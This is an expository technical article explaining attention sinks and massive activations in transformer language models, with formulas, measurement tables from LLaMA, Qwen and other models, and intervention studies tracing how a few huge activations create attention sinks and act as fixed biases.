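# Attention Sinks and Massive Activations: Their Role in Keeping Language-Model Hidden States Stable over Long Contexts

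## What attention sinks and massive activations are

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns found inside transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and most other software that generates text. An attention sink is a token, typically the first in a text, that receives a large share of the model's attention almost regardless of what the token means. Massive activations are a handful of internal numbers, usually found at the same tokens, that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Both appear in most of the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that researchers have checked for them. They matter to anyone who trims a model's memory of a long text or tries to read information out of its internal state.

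### The parts of a transformer involved

A language model is trained to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It first turns every token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and then revises the vectors in a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state*. Each number in it is an *activation*, and each of the $d$ places in the list is a *dimension*. Many of the measurements below are from LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, which has 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096.

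Layers revise a hidden state by adding to it. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which handles every token separately. If $h$ is a token's vector and $F$ is what either block computes, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)),$$

where in an attention block $F$ also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. The running sum is the *residual stream*. A large number that an early block adds to the stream stays there, layer after layer, until some later block adds a number of opposite sign.

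RMSNorm is the step that rescales the vector before a block receives it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}.$$

The denominator is the vector's root-mean-square size, and $g_i$ is a gain the model learns for each dimension. (Some models, such as GPT-2, use the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean.) Every block therefore gets an input of roughly the same overall size, however large the stream has grown. But normalization rescales only the copy that goes into the block. The stream keeps its raw values, so very large numbers can persist there.

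An attention block consists of several *heads* working in parallel, 32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B. For each token, a head multiplies the normalized hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key decides how much of token $j$'s value goes into the update for token $i$. The head takes the dot product of the two, divides by the square root of their length $d_h$, and passes all the resulting scores through a softmax:

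$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\,v_j .$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $o_i$ is the head's output. LLaMA models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the scores reflect how far apart two tokens are.

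The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each token sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Reducing the weight on one token increases the weight on others. The sums stop at $i$ because a *causal mask* sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so no token receives information from the text after it. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of one, and it is the only token visible from every position.

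Because of the causal mask, later text cannot change an earlier token's key and value, so software that runs a model computes them once and stores them in the *KV cache*. Every new token attends to this cache, which grows with the text. To save memory, some systems delete entries from the cache, which is called *eviction*, but evicting the sink tokens can severely degrade the model's output. A model also has a *trained length*, the longest sequence in tokens that it saw in training (1,024 for GPT-2, 2,048 for OPT-6.7B). Training does not directly test how hidden states behave beyond this length.

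Two measuring tools complete the list. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. LLaMA2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles, so its average uncertainty is that of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. A *linear readout* is a score computed as a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates, $\sum_i w_i h_i$. One example is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect, say, whether a statement is false. Another is the projection of a hidden state onto a direction that represents a concept. Each dimension contributes its weight times its value, so a dimension with huge values can dominate the score even when its weight is modest.

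### Attention sinks and how to count them

Xiao and colleagues gave the attention sink its name in 2023, after plotting attention weights and finding that many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens. Plots do not scale well to models with a thousand heads, however. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed a way of counting instead. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the sink score of token $k$ is the average attention it gets from itself and from every token after it:

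$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}.$$

The sink ratio is then the share of all heads, over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, whose score passes a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink ratio of token } k = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (l,h) \text{ with } \alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}.$$

Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and $T$ to 64. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token a score of about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the threshold. They acknowledge that no principle determines the choice of 0.3. The sink ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, and falls faster under a stricter threshold, so sink ratios are comparable only at the same $\epsilon$ and $T$. A sink ratio of 92% means that 92% of heads exceed the threshold, not that 92% of all attention goes to the first token.

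They computed the first token's sink ratio for ordinary text, sequences of random tokens, and a single random token repeated throughout.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |

The random-token column is the best evidence that the sink has little to do with meaning, since random sequences have no meaning. The zeros in the last column occur because, in the LLaMA and Mistral models, a run of identical tokens at the start of a text produces identical hidden states, as Gu and colleagues prove. Every token in the run is then as much a sink as the first, and attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, which keeps repeated tokens distinguishable, and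 it keeps most of its sink heads.

Even Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million parameters, has attention sinks. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, barely changed the ratio in LLaMA2-7B (92.47% to 92.88%) and LLaMA3-8B (99.02% to 98.85%), but lowered it to 88.34% in Mistral-7B.

### Massive activations

The second phenomenon, massive activations, consists of unusually large values in a model's hidden states. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden states of the same text at the same layer. They call this definition loose, but when LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at each layer meet it.

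| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions of the massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477.3; 156.9 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51.0; 50.5; 47.1 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,014.5; 467.8; 302.8 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

The largest value in LLaMA2-7B is more than 10,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-13B, the values drop so steeply after the second-largest that almost any threshold would have given the same count. The count is less clear-cut for LLaMA2-7B, whose fifth-largest value, 156.9, passes the first test and, at nearly 800 times the median, comes close to passing the second. Sun and colleagues do not count it. LLaMA2-70B, the largest model in the family, has values above 15,000.

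Sun and colleagues ran several models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each and found massive activations in the middle layers. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, where a single feed-forward block produces them. They stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear at layer 4. Each model's massive activations occur in the same dimensions whatever the text.

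The tokens that carry massive activations vary more from model to model, and Sun and colleagues sort the models into three classes. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token carries them. In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first period or newline carries them too. The figure of four comes from two dimensions on each of these two tokens, and a text with neither mark has only two massive activations. In the third class, which comprises LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, massive activations can also occur on other delimiters and on words with little content, such as "and", "from" and "of". In Mixtral-8x7B, these tokens are mostly early in a long text.

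These locations link the two phenomena. From layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onward, just after the massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the two tokens that carry them. The first token is therefore usually a sink but not always the only one, so a sink ratio for the first token alone understates the concentration in models of the second and third class.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

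Massive activations are easy to confuse with *outlier dimensions*, which the literature calls outlier features. Dettmers and colleagues described these in 2022 while working on ways to store models in fewer bits. They are dimensions whose values are unusually large across many tokens. If the hidden states of a text form a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, an outlier dimension is a column with large values in many rows, while a massive activation is a single cell with a very large value.

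Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions are the same ones that hold massive activations. They applied the 2022 test, which counts a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them held massive activations. Part of this result follows from the definitions. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 245 tokens, so huge values on one or two tokens could never qualify a dimension by themselves. The check also shows that dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, and their counterparts in the 13B model, do not have large values on enough of the other tokens to pass the test. It covers only those two models.

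The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Leaving the first token out of an average removes that token's massive activations but does not correct a column that is large on hundreds of other tokens.

### Newer models

The magnitudes and the three classes were measured in 2024 on models that are now old, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports it in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two families of open-weight models from Alibaba. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the massive activations enter at layer 7 and disappear in the last two. The same paper tests most of the argument about meaning by placing each vocabulary item in turn at the start of a text and checking whether it acquires massive activations. In Qwen3 8B, 151,830 of 151,936 items did. Across the models tested, the few exceptions were mainly rare characters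 from scripts with little training data.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the 2024 criterion to a wider range of models, including newer ones. It found massive activations in Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, where some values exceeded 65,536, about the largest number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold. The three classes did not cover every case. In two of the Gemma 3 models and the older Falcon-7B, massive activations also fell on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". In the Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 models, they appeared only when the input began with the special marker that opens a sequence, which Sun and colleagues had left out of their main runs. Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2-7B, with or without the marker.

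## How a few huge activations turn a token into an attention sink

Massive activations and attention sinks usually fall on the same tokens, and in Llama and Qwen models researchers can trace through the weights how the activations lead to the sinks. The fullest account is the 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues, a different group from the one that named massive activations in 2024. In their account, early attention blocks turn the first token's hidden state toward a particular direction. A feed-forward block converts that direction into a few enormous values, which stay in the residual stream through the middle layers. Normalization then shrinks everything else in the token's vector to almost nothing. Later attention heads therefore get nearly the same input from this token in every text, and some have learned queries that match it.

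### Why the first token, and sometimes a period

Since the first token can attend only to itself, the softmax drops out of its calculation. If $x$ is the token's normalized hidden state, the attention block computes

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{H} W_O^{(n)} W_V^{(n)} x = W_{VO}\,x,$$

where $W_V^{(n)}$ produces the value vector of head $n$ and $W_O^{(n)}$ maps it back to the full width of the model. The matrix $W_{VO}$ contains only learned weights, so the first token goes through the same linear map in every prompt. At later positions the output also depends on the words that came before. According to Sun and colleagues, the fixed map steers first tokens toward a single *trigger direction*, to which a later feed-forward block is extremely sensitive.

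Their test of vocabulary items at the start of a text fits this account. Across the seven models, the share of items that acquired massive activations there ranged from 98.40% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. The same items rarely did so at later positions. The few items that did not acquire them at the start had embeddings that had stayed close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated such rare tokens. The map therefore seems to work on embeddings shaped by training, not on arbitrary vectors.

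The hidden states of delimiters such as periods and newlines can also come to point in the same direction, but through a different mechanism. Delimiter embeddings are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's learned gain vector in the early layers, so multiplying by the gains makes their normalized vectors unusually large. In many early heads, a period then attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. This leaves it almost as isolated from other tokens as a first token is, so nearly the same fixed map applies to it.

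This explanation is incomplete because it relies on the token's embedding. Every period in a text has the same embedding, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first period or newline has massive activations, and in LLaMA2-13B no period or newline does.

### The quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward blocks of these models use a design called SwiGLU. For a normalized input $x$, such a block computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

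where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The block has thousands of intermediate units, and each multiplies two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through SiLU. That function leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

Suppose for the moment that SiLU leaves every number unchanged. Each unit then outputs the product of two linear functions of $x$, so every coordinate $k$ of the block's output is a quadratic function of the input:

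$$F(x)_k \approx x^{\top} S_k\, x,$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. In most dimensions, no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. In the dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If $s$ is its unit eigenvector, the output is roughly

$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta,$$

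where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. The second step holds because RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, once the gains have been folded into the weight matrices.

The vector $s$ is the trigger direction, and the formula makes the block very selective. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096, which gives an output of about $\lambda_k$. A vector aligned exactly with $s$ gives 4,096 times as much, and one at 60 degrees to $s$ still gives 1,024 times as much.

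The large eigenvalue comes from a few intermediate units. Their rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are almost parallel, so each unit roughly squares a single projection of the input, and $W_{\text{down}}$ then multiplies the result by an abnormally large weight. All the massive dimensions of LLaMA2-7B share nearly the same $s$ and differ in $\lambda_k$, so they become huge together and in nearly fixed ratios. Across 100 sequences in a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, each about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude.

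The assumption about SiLU is poor for most models. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared SiLU's inputs and outputs for first tokens in six models. If SiLU left its inputs unchanged, the cosine similarity between inputs and outputs and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. Only LLaMA2-7B comes close. They also found that a single dimension of the block's input largely determines whether the block produces massive activations. The table gives that dimension's index and the sign its value must have.

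| Model | Layer | Trigger dimension | Sign | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 0.30 | 0.12 |

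In one random sequence Mao and colleagues gave to LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, while the other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0. Every other coordinate of the first token was below 2 in absolute value. To test whether this one value mattered, they fed the block random vectors unrelated to any text and swapped each vector's largest entry into dimension 894. The output had massive activations, but not when they swapped the largest entry into dimension 0 or 1742 instead.

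They also proved a version of the quadratic law without the assumption. If one input coordinate $x_i$ grows while the rest stay fixed, the output approaches $x_i^2$ times a constant vector, because SiLU passes units with positive sums and suppresses those with negative sums. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 units contributes almost all of that vector. The amplifier is therefore quadratic in a wider class of models than the original derivation covers, but its output depends on the sign of the input. The pure formula gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, but in these models only one of the two triggers the massive activations.

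The RMSNorm step before the feed-forward block also contributes to massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's normalized vector in Qwen3-4B suddenly becomes much larger than those of other tokens at layer 7, where the massive activations arise. Its values there lie mostly in dimensions with large learned gains. Removing this RMSNorm step made the massive activations much smaller but did not eliminate them. When the researchers removed the feed-forward block instead, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers but faded in the deeper ones. Other parts of the network can apparently start the growth without this block, but not sustain it.

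### Plateau and cancellation

The values then stay almost constant through the middle layers. Sun and colleagues found that what each block there adds to these dimensions is typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than what the residual stream already holds. Near the end, one or a few blocks output values of about the same size as the huge activations but with the opposite sign, which brings the sum back to the normal range.

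| Model | Number of layers | Layers where the values enter | Layers where they cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In every model in the table, the huge values enter through feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks contribute to some of the cancellations, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block does all of the cancelling. The cancellation plausibly helps the model predict the second token. The model makes that prediction from the first token's final hidden state, after RMSNorm rescales it again. If the huge values were still present, the prediction could hardly depend on what the first token was.

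Shi and colleagues independently found a single layer of emergence in each of ten models. It is layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, which matches the table, and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, the first of the two layers the table lists. Their result of layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to reconcile with that of Mao and colleagues, who found emergence at layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built on the same base model.

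Shi and colleagues also report that massive activations occur again in the last two layers, but they don't propose a mechanism. Cancellation may be the reason, because a block must output about −2,500 to remove a value of 2,500 from the residual stream.

### How normalization turns the spike into a sink

The huge values affect attention only through RMSNorm. A worked example with the averages from LLaMA2-7B shows what happens. Take a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 2,557, another is −1,507 and the other 4,094 are about 0.5 in size. (The median in this model is nearer 0.2, so 0.5 is generous to the small coordinates.) Leaving out the learned gains, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by

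$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094\times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4 .$$

| | Before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| First massive activation | 2,557 | 55.1 |
| Second massive activation | −1,507 | −32.5 |
| Each other coordinate of the same token | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Each coordinate of an ordinary token | 0.5 | 1 |

This step leaves the two large values at moderate sizes. No coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ afterward, however large it was before, which keeps the inputs of later blocks in a manageable range. But the two large values account for 99.99% of the vector's squared length, so the other 4,094 coordinates reach the attention block about 93 times smaller than the same coordinates of an ordinary token. Those 4,094 coordinates hold any information the hidden state has about the token's meaning.

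Two tokens with the same pair of massive activations are therefore almost interchangeable after normalization. Even if all 4,094 small coordinates had opposite signs in the two vectors, their cosine similarity would still be 0.9998. Scaling both massive activations by the same factor also makes no difference.

Measurements agree with the arithmetic. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of the tokens that will carry massive activations point in various directions before layer 2 writes those activations, and their cosine similarities are close to 1 afterward. Shi and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-4B when they compared the first token across inputs ranging from common-sense questions to mathematics. They also found that the massive activations emerged at the same layer in texts of about ten tokens and of more than 1,000.

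A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. The key matrix $W_K$ has one column for each dimension of the hidden state, and the key of the token in the example is

$$k_{\text{sink}} = W_K\,x \approx 55.1\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns for the two massive dimensions. An ordinary key mixes all 4,096 columns in proportions that depend on the word and its context. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space, which in LLaMA2-7B has 128. The key therefore behaves much like a parameter of the model, and training can adjust the queries of a head to match it.

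A constant key does not attract attention by itself. In sink heads, but not in other heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The evidence for this geometry is weaker than the evidence for the earlier steps. Part of it is a two-dimensional t-SNE projection of the queries and keys in one representative head of each kind, and t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully.

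The attention scores are more direct evidence. The 2024 study found that in LLaMA2-7B, after the massive activations appear, the scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative and the scores toward the tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The softmax exaggerates such gaps. With made-up but typical numbers, a sink with a score of 1 among 100 other tokens with scores of −4 gets $e^{1}/(e^{1}+100\,e^{-4})$, or about 60% of the attention.

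### Tests of the causal claim

If massive activations cause attention sinks, they should appear no later than the sinks. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared the layer where the first token's activations jump most with the layer where the attention it receives jumps most. The jump in activations came two layers earlier in GPT-2 small, one layer earlier in Pythia-410m and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B. This order counts against the hypothesis Li set out to test, that the attention pattern produces the huge values as an overshoot.

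In Qwen3-4B, massive activations don't precede every attention sink. Sinks appear consistently in the layers after layer 7, but Shi and colleagues also saw one in layer 7 itself. That layer's attention block runs before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations, so the massive activations cannot have caused this sink. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token's hidden state already has a fixed direction by then. Attention heads could match that direction before any huge value exists.

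Mao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2-1B ten ordinary sentences and overwrote the first token's value in the trigger dimension, 894, at the input of the feed-forward block in layer 2. They then measured the average attention to the first token in layer 3. With the original value of 8.8, the first token received 0.89 of the attention. With values of −7.5 and below, it received about 0.46, and at −25 the massive activations were gone. The standard deviation across sentences was below 0.03.

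However, this dimension does not control the sink by itself. The sink score stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including zero. Ordinary tokens have values near zero in this dimension and are not sinks, so something else in the first token's vector must keep its score high at those values. The remaining score of 0.46 is also substantial. In a 20-token sentence, the first token would receive 0.18 on average if attention were spread evenly over all visible tokens. The experiment shows that a strongly negative value can remove about half of the sink in one layer of one small model. Mao and colleagues did not repeat it in the other five.

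Li removed the massive activations in each of the three models by clamping the three largest dimensions of the residual stream to zero or to their median at every layer. In Llama-3-8B, these were dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062, the same three that Sun and colleagues had identified from the model's feed-forward weights.

| Model | Normalization | Attention to first token before clamping | After clamping |
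|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | LayerNorm | 0.640 | 0.713 |

In Llama-3-8B the sink nearly disappeared. The texts were 128 tokens long, and at that length uniform attention would give the first token about 0.04. Each token's attention to itself and to the token before it hardly changed, so the freed attention spread widely instead of moving to another sink. The sink did not change in GPT-2 and grew slightly in Pythia. Clamping three random dimensions had almost no effect.

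Li concludes that models with RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding (the rotation of queries and keys by position) produce their sinks through a few massive dimensions, while LayerNorm models produce them in some other way. Three models are too few to establish which difference matters, especially since Llama-3-8B is about 20 times the size of Pythia-410m and the three models encode position differently. LayerNorm divides by the spread of the values, so it would flatten a token with massive activations much as RMSNorm does, and the flattening alone cannot explain the contrast. The evidence is also limited because the experiment used only eight sequences, clamped only three dimensions, and changed them throughout the network instead of at one point.

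There is thus good evidence that massive activations cause sinks in Llama-3-8B and partial evidence in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but sinks do not generally require them. Some models trained with the huge values suppressed still form sinks, which supports the same conclusion. Clamping also badly damaged all three models, raising their cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, while clamping random dimensions raised it by at most 0.18. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks, so losing the sink cannot explain the damage in those models, and the massive dimensions must contribute something else to the computation. Zeroing the values at a single layer of a trained model is a more precise way to identify that contribution.

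## The view that massive activations are fixed biases the model needs

Sun and colleagues ran that experiment in the 2024 paper that named massive activations, and concluded that the huge values act as biases. In a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, the bias $b$ is the part of the output that doesn't depend on the input. In their view, a language model stores such constants in the hidden states of a few tokens whose own content matters little, and its later layers depend on them.

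Sun and colleagues also use this view to conjecture why the values occur where they do. Every training text has a first token, and every later position can attend to it, so a constant stored there is available throughout the text. Periods, newlines and words such as "of" carry little meaning, so overwriting their hidden states loses little. The values may appear only after a few layers because the model first needs to process the token's own meaning and pass it on to other tokens.

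### The zero and mean interventions

The researchers ran LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B up to the layer where massive activations first appear, replaced only those values in the hidden state, and continued the computation as normal. In one version they set the values to zero, and in the other they set each to its average over 100 sequences. They measured perplexity on WikiText, web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

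| Model | Edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

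Guessing would score about 40% on these questions, since three of the sets offer two answers and the other two offer four. Both models therefore did no better than chance once their massive activations were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not lower their scores.

A massive activation can be written as $a = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is its average over many texts and $\delta$ is whatever varies from text to text. Any information that the value's size carries about the text has to be in $\delta$. Setting $a$ to $\mu$ removes only $\delta$, and this raised perplexity by at most 0.02. Setting $a$ to zero removes $\mu$ as well, and the models collapsed, so the damage comes from losing the constant $\mu$.

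The mean edit removed little because $\delta$ was already small. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations average −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of about 1% of those means, and RMSNorm cancels any scaling common to both. But the edit doesn't remove all dependence on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, it changes the values on the first period or newline without moving them to another token, so later layers could still use the position of that mark.

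Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test on vision transformers with *registers*, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. They replaced the registers' entire hidden states, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the four models tested, so the registers' states can be the same for every image with almost no effect on accuracy.

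### The constant part of the attention output

Constants in one token's hidden state reach other tokens through attention. If $C$ is the set of sink tokens in a text, a head's output for token $i$ splits into two sums:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in C,\; j \le i} A_{i,j}\,v_j \;+ \sum_{j \notin C,\; j \le i} A_{i,j}\,v_j .$$

The sink tokens' normalized hidden states are nearly the same in every text, so the value vectors in the first sum are too. If every query also gives the sink tokens about the same weight, the first sum is about the same vector for every $i$, and the head behaves as if a bias were added to its output.

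Sun and colleagues plotted the first sum for LLaMA2-7B with the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sink tokens are "Summer" and the first period. The sum was nearly identical across tokens. For four other prompts, the sums also closely resembled one another within each of layers 3, 15 and 30.

This evidence is visual and comes from short prompts in one model. The sum also need not be constant across tokens in every head. A head that gave the sink 90% of its attention for one token and 50% for another would add vectors with the same direction but different sizes. The view that sinks let heads do nothing relies on this variation.

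### Giving each head its own key and value

If models build these constants out of ordinary tokens because they have nowhere else to put them, a built-in place should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues therefore gave each head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, which are learned parameters and don't depend on the text. Every query can attend to this pair as if it were one more token:

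$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}\,v_j + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_h}}\,v'}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}} + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_h}}} .$$

The paper compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about two billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learnable sink token in front of every training text, and one had the extra keys and values. All three reached the same validation score, 3.04. (The paper calls this figure perplexity, but it is more likely cross-entropy, which would make the perplexity about 21.) The first two models developed massive activations. The third did not, and its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

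Attention stayed concentrated in the third model, though. Most of it went to the extra key, even in the first layer.

Three other designs failed to remove the massive activations. One fixed $k'$ and $v'$ at zero, so that a query could attend to a position that added nothing to the output. Another added an extra learned coordinate to the queries and keys. The third added a learned vector $v'$ directly to each head's output, outside the softmax. Its failure counts against a strict reading of "bias", because this design already gave the model a constant in each head's output. Massive activations disappeared only when the constant also had a learnable key and was included in the softmax with the text tokens.

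### The weights behind the constants

Deleting the weights that produce the constants has much the same effect as deleting the constants. In the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024, *House of Cards*) ranked the intermediate units by the size of their output for the beginning-of-sequence token. They called the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed the top units *massive weights*. In Llama-3-8B, the rows for the top five units hold 40,960 numbers, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters.

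They zeroed the five pairs of rows in that block, and in a separate test they zeroed everything in both matrices except those rows. The table gives WikiText perplexity, with average accuracy on five question sets in brackets.

| Model | Layer | Original | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 5.75 (73.0%) | 104.57 (39.4%) | 10.15 (71.0%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 2.68 (80.1%) | 11,135.81 (38.9%) | 3.47 (59.4%) |
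| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 1.41 (81.3%) | 1,785.56 (38.1%) | 2.47 (76.4%) |

Oh and colleagues infer that pretraining concentrates its learning on the massive weights. The results are also consistent with a weaker claim, that these models need the constants this one block writes but can do without much of its other computation. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping only one unit's rows preserved almost all of the original accuracy. The 70B model lost much more, so the rest of the block clearly matters in that model.

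In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single parameter, which they call a *super weight*, can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. A super weight is an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$, whose rows correspond to the dimensions of the hidden state. Apple's post about the research, *The Super Weight*, lists it in row 2533 for LLaMA2-7B, row 4743 for LLaMA2-13B and row 2070 for Mistral-7B, the same dimensions in which Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. According to Apple, removing thousands of other outlier weights, some larger than the super weight, caused only marginal harm.

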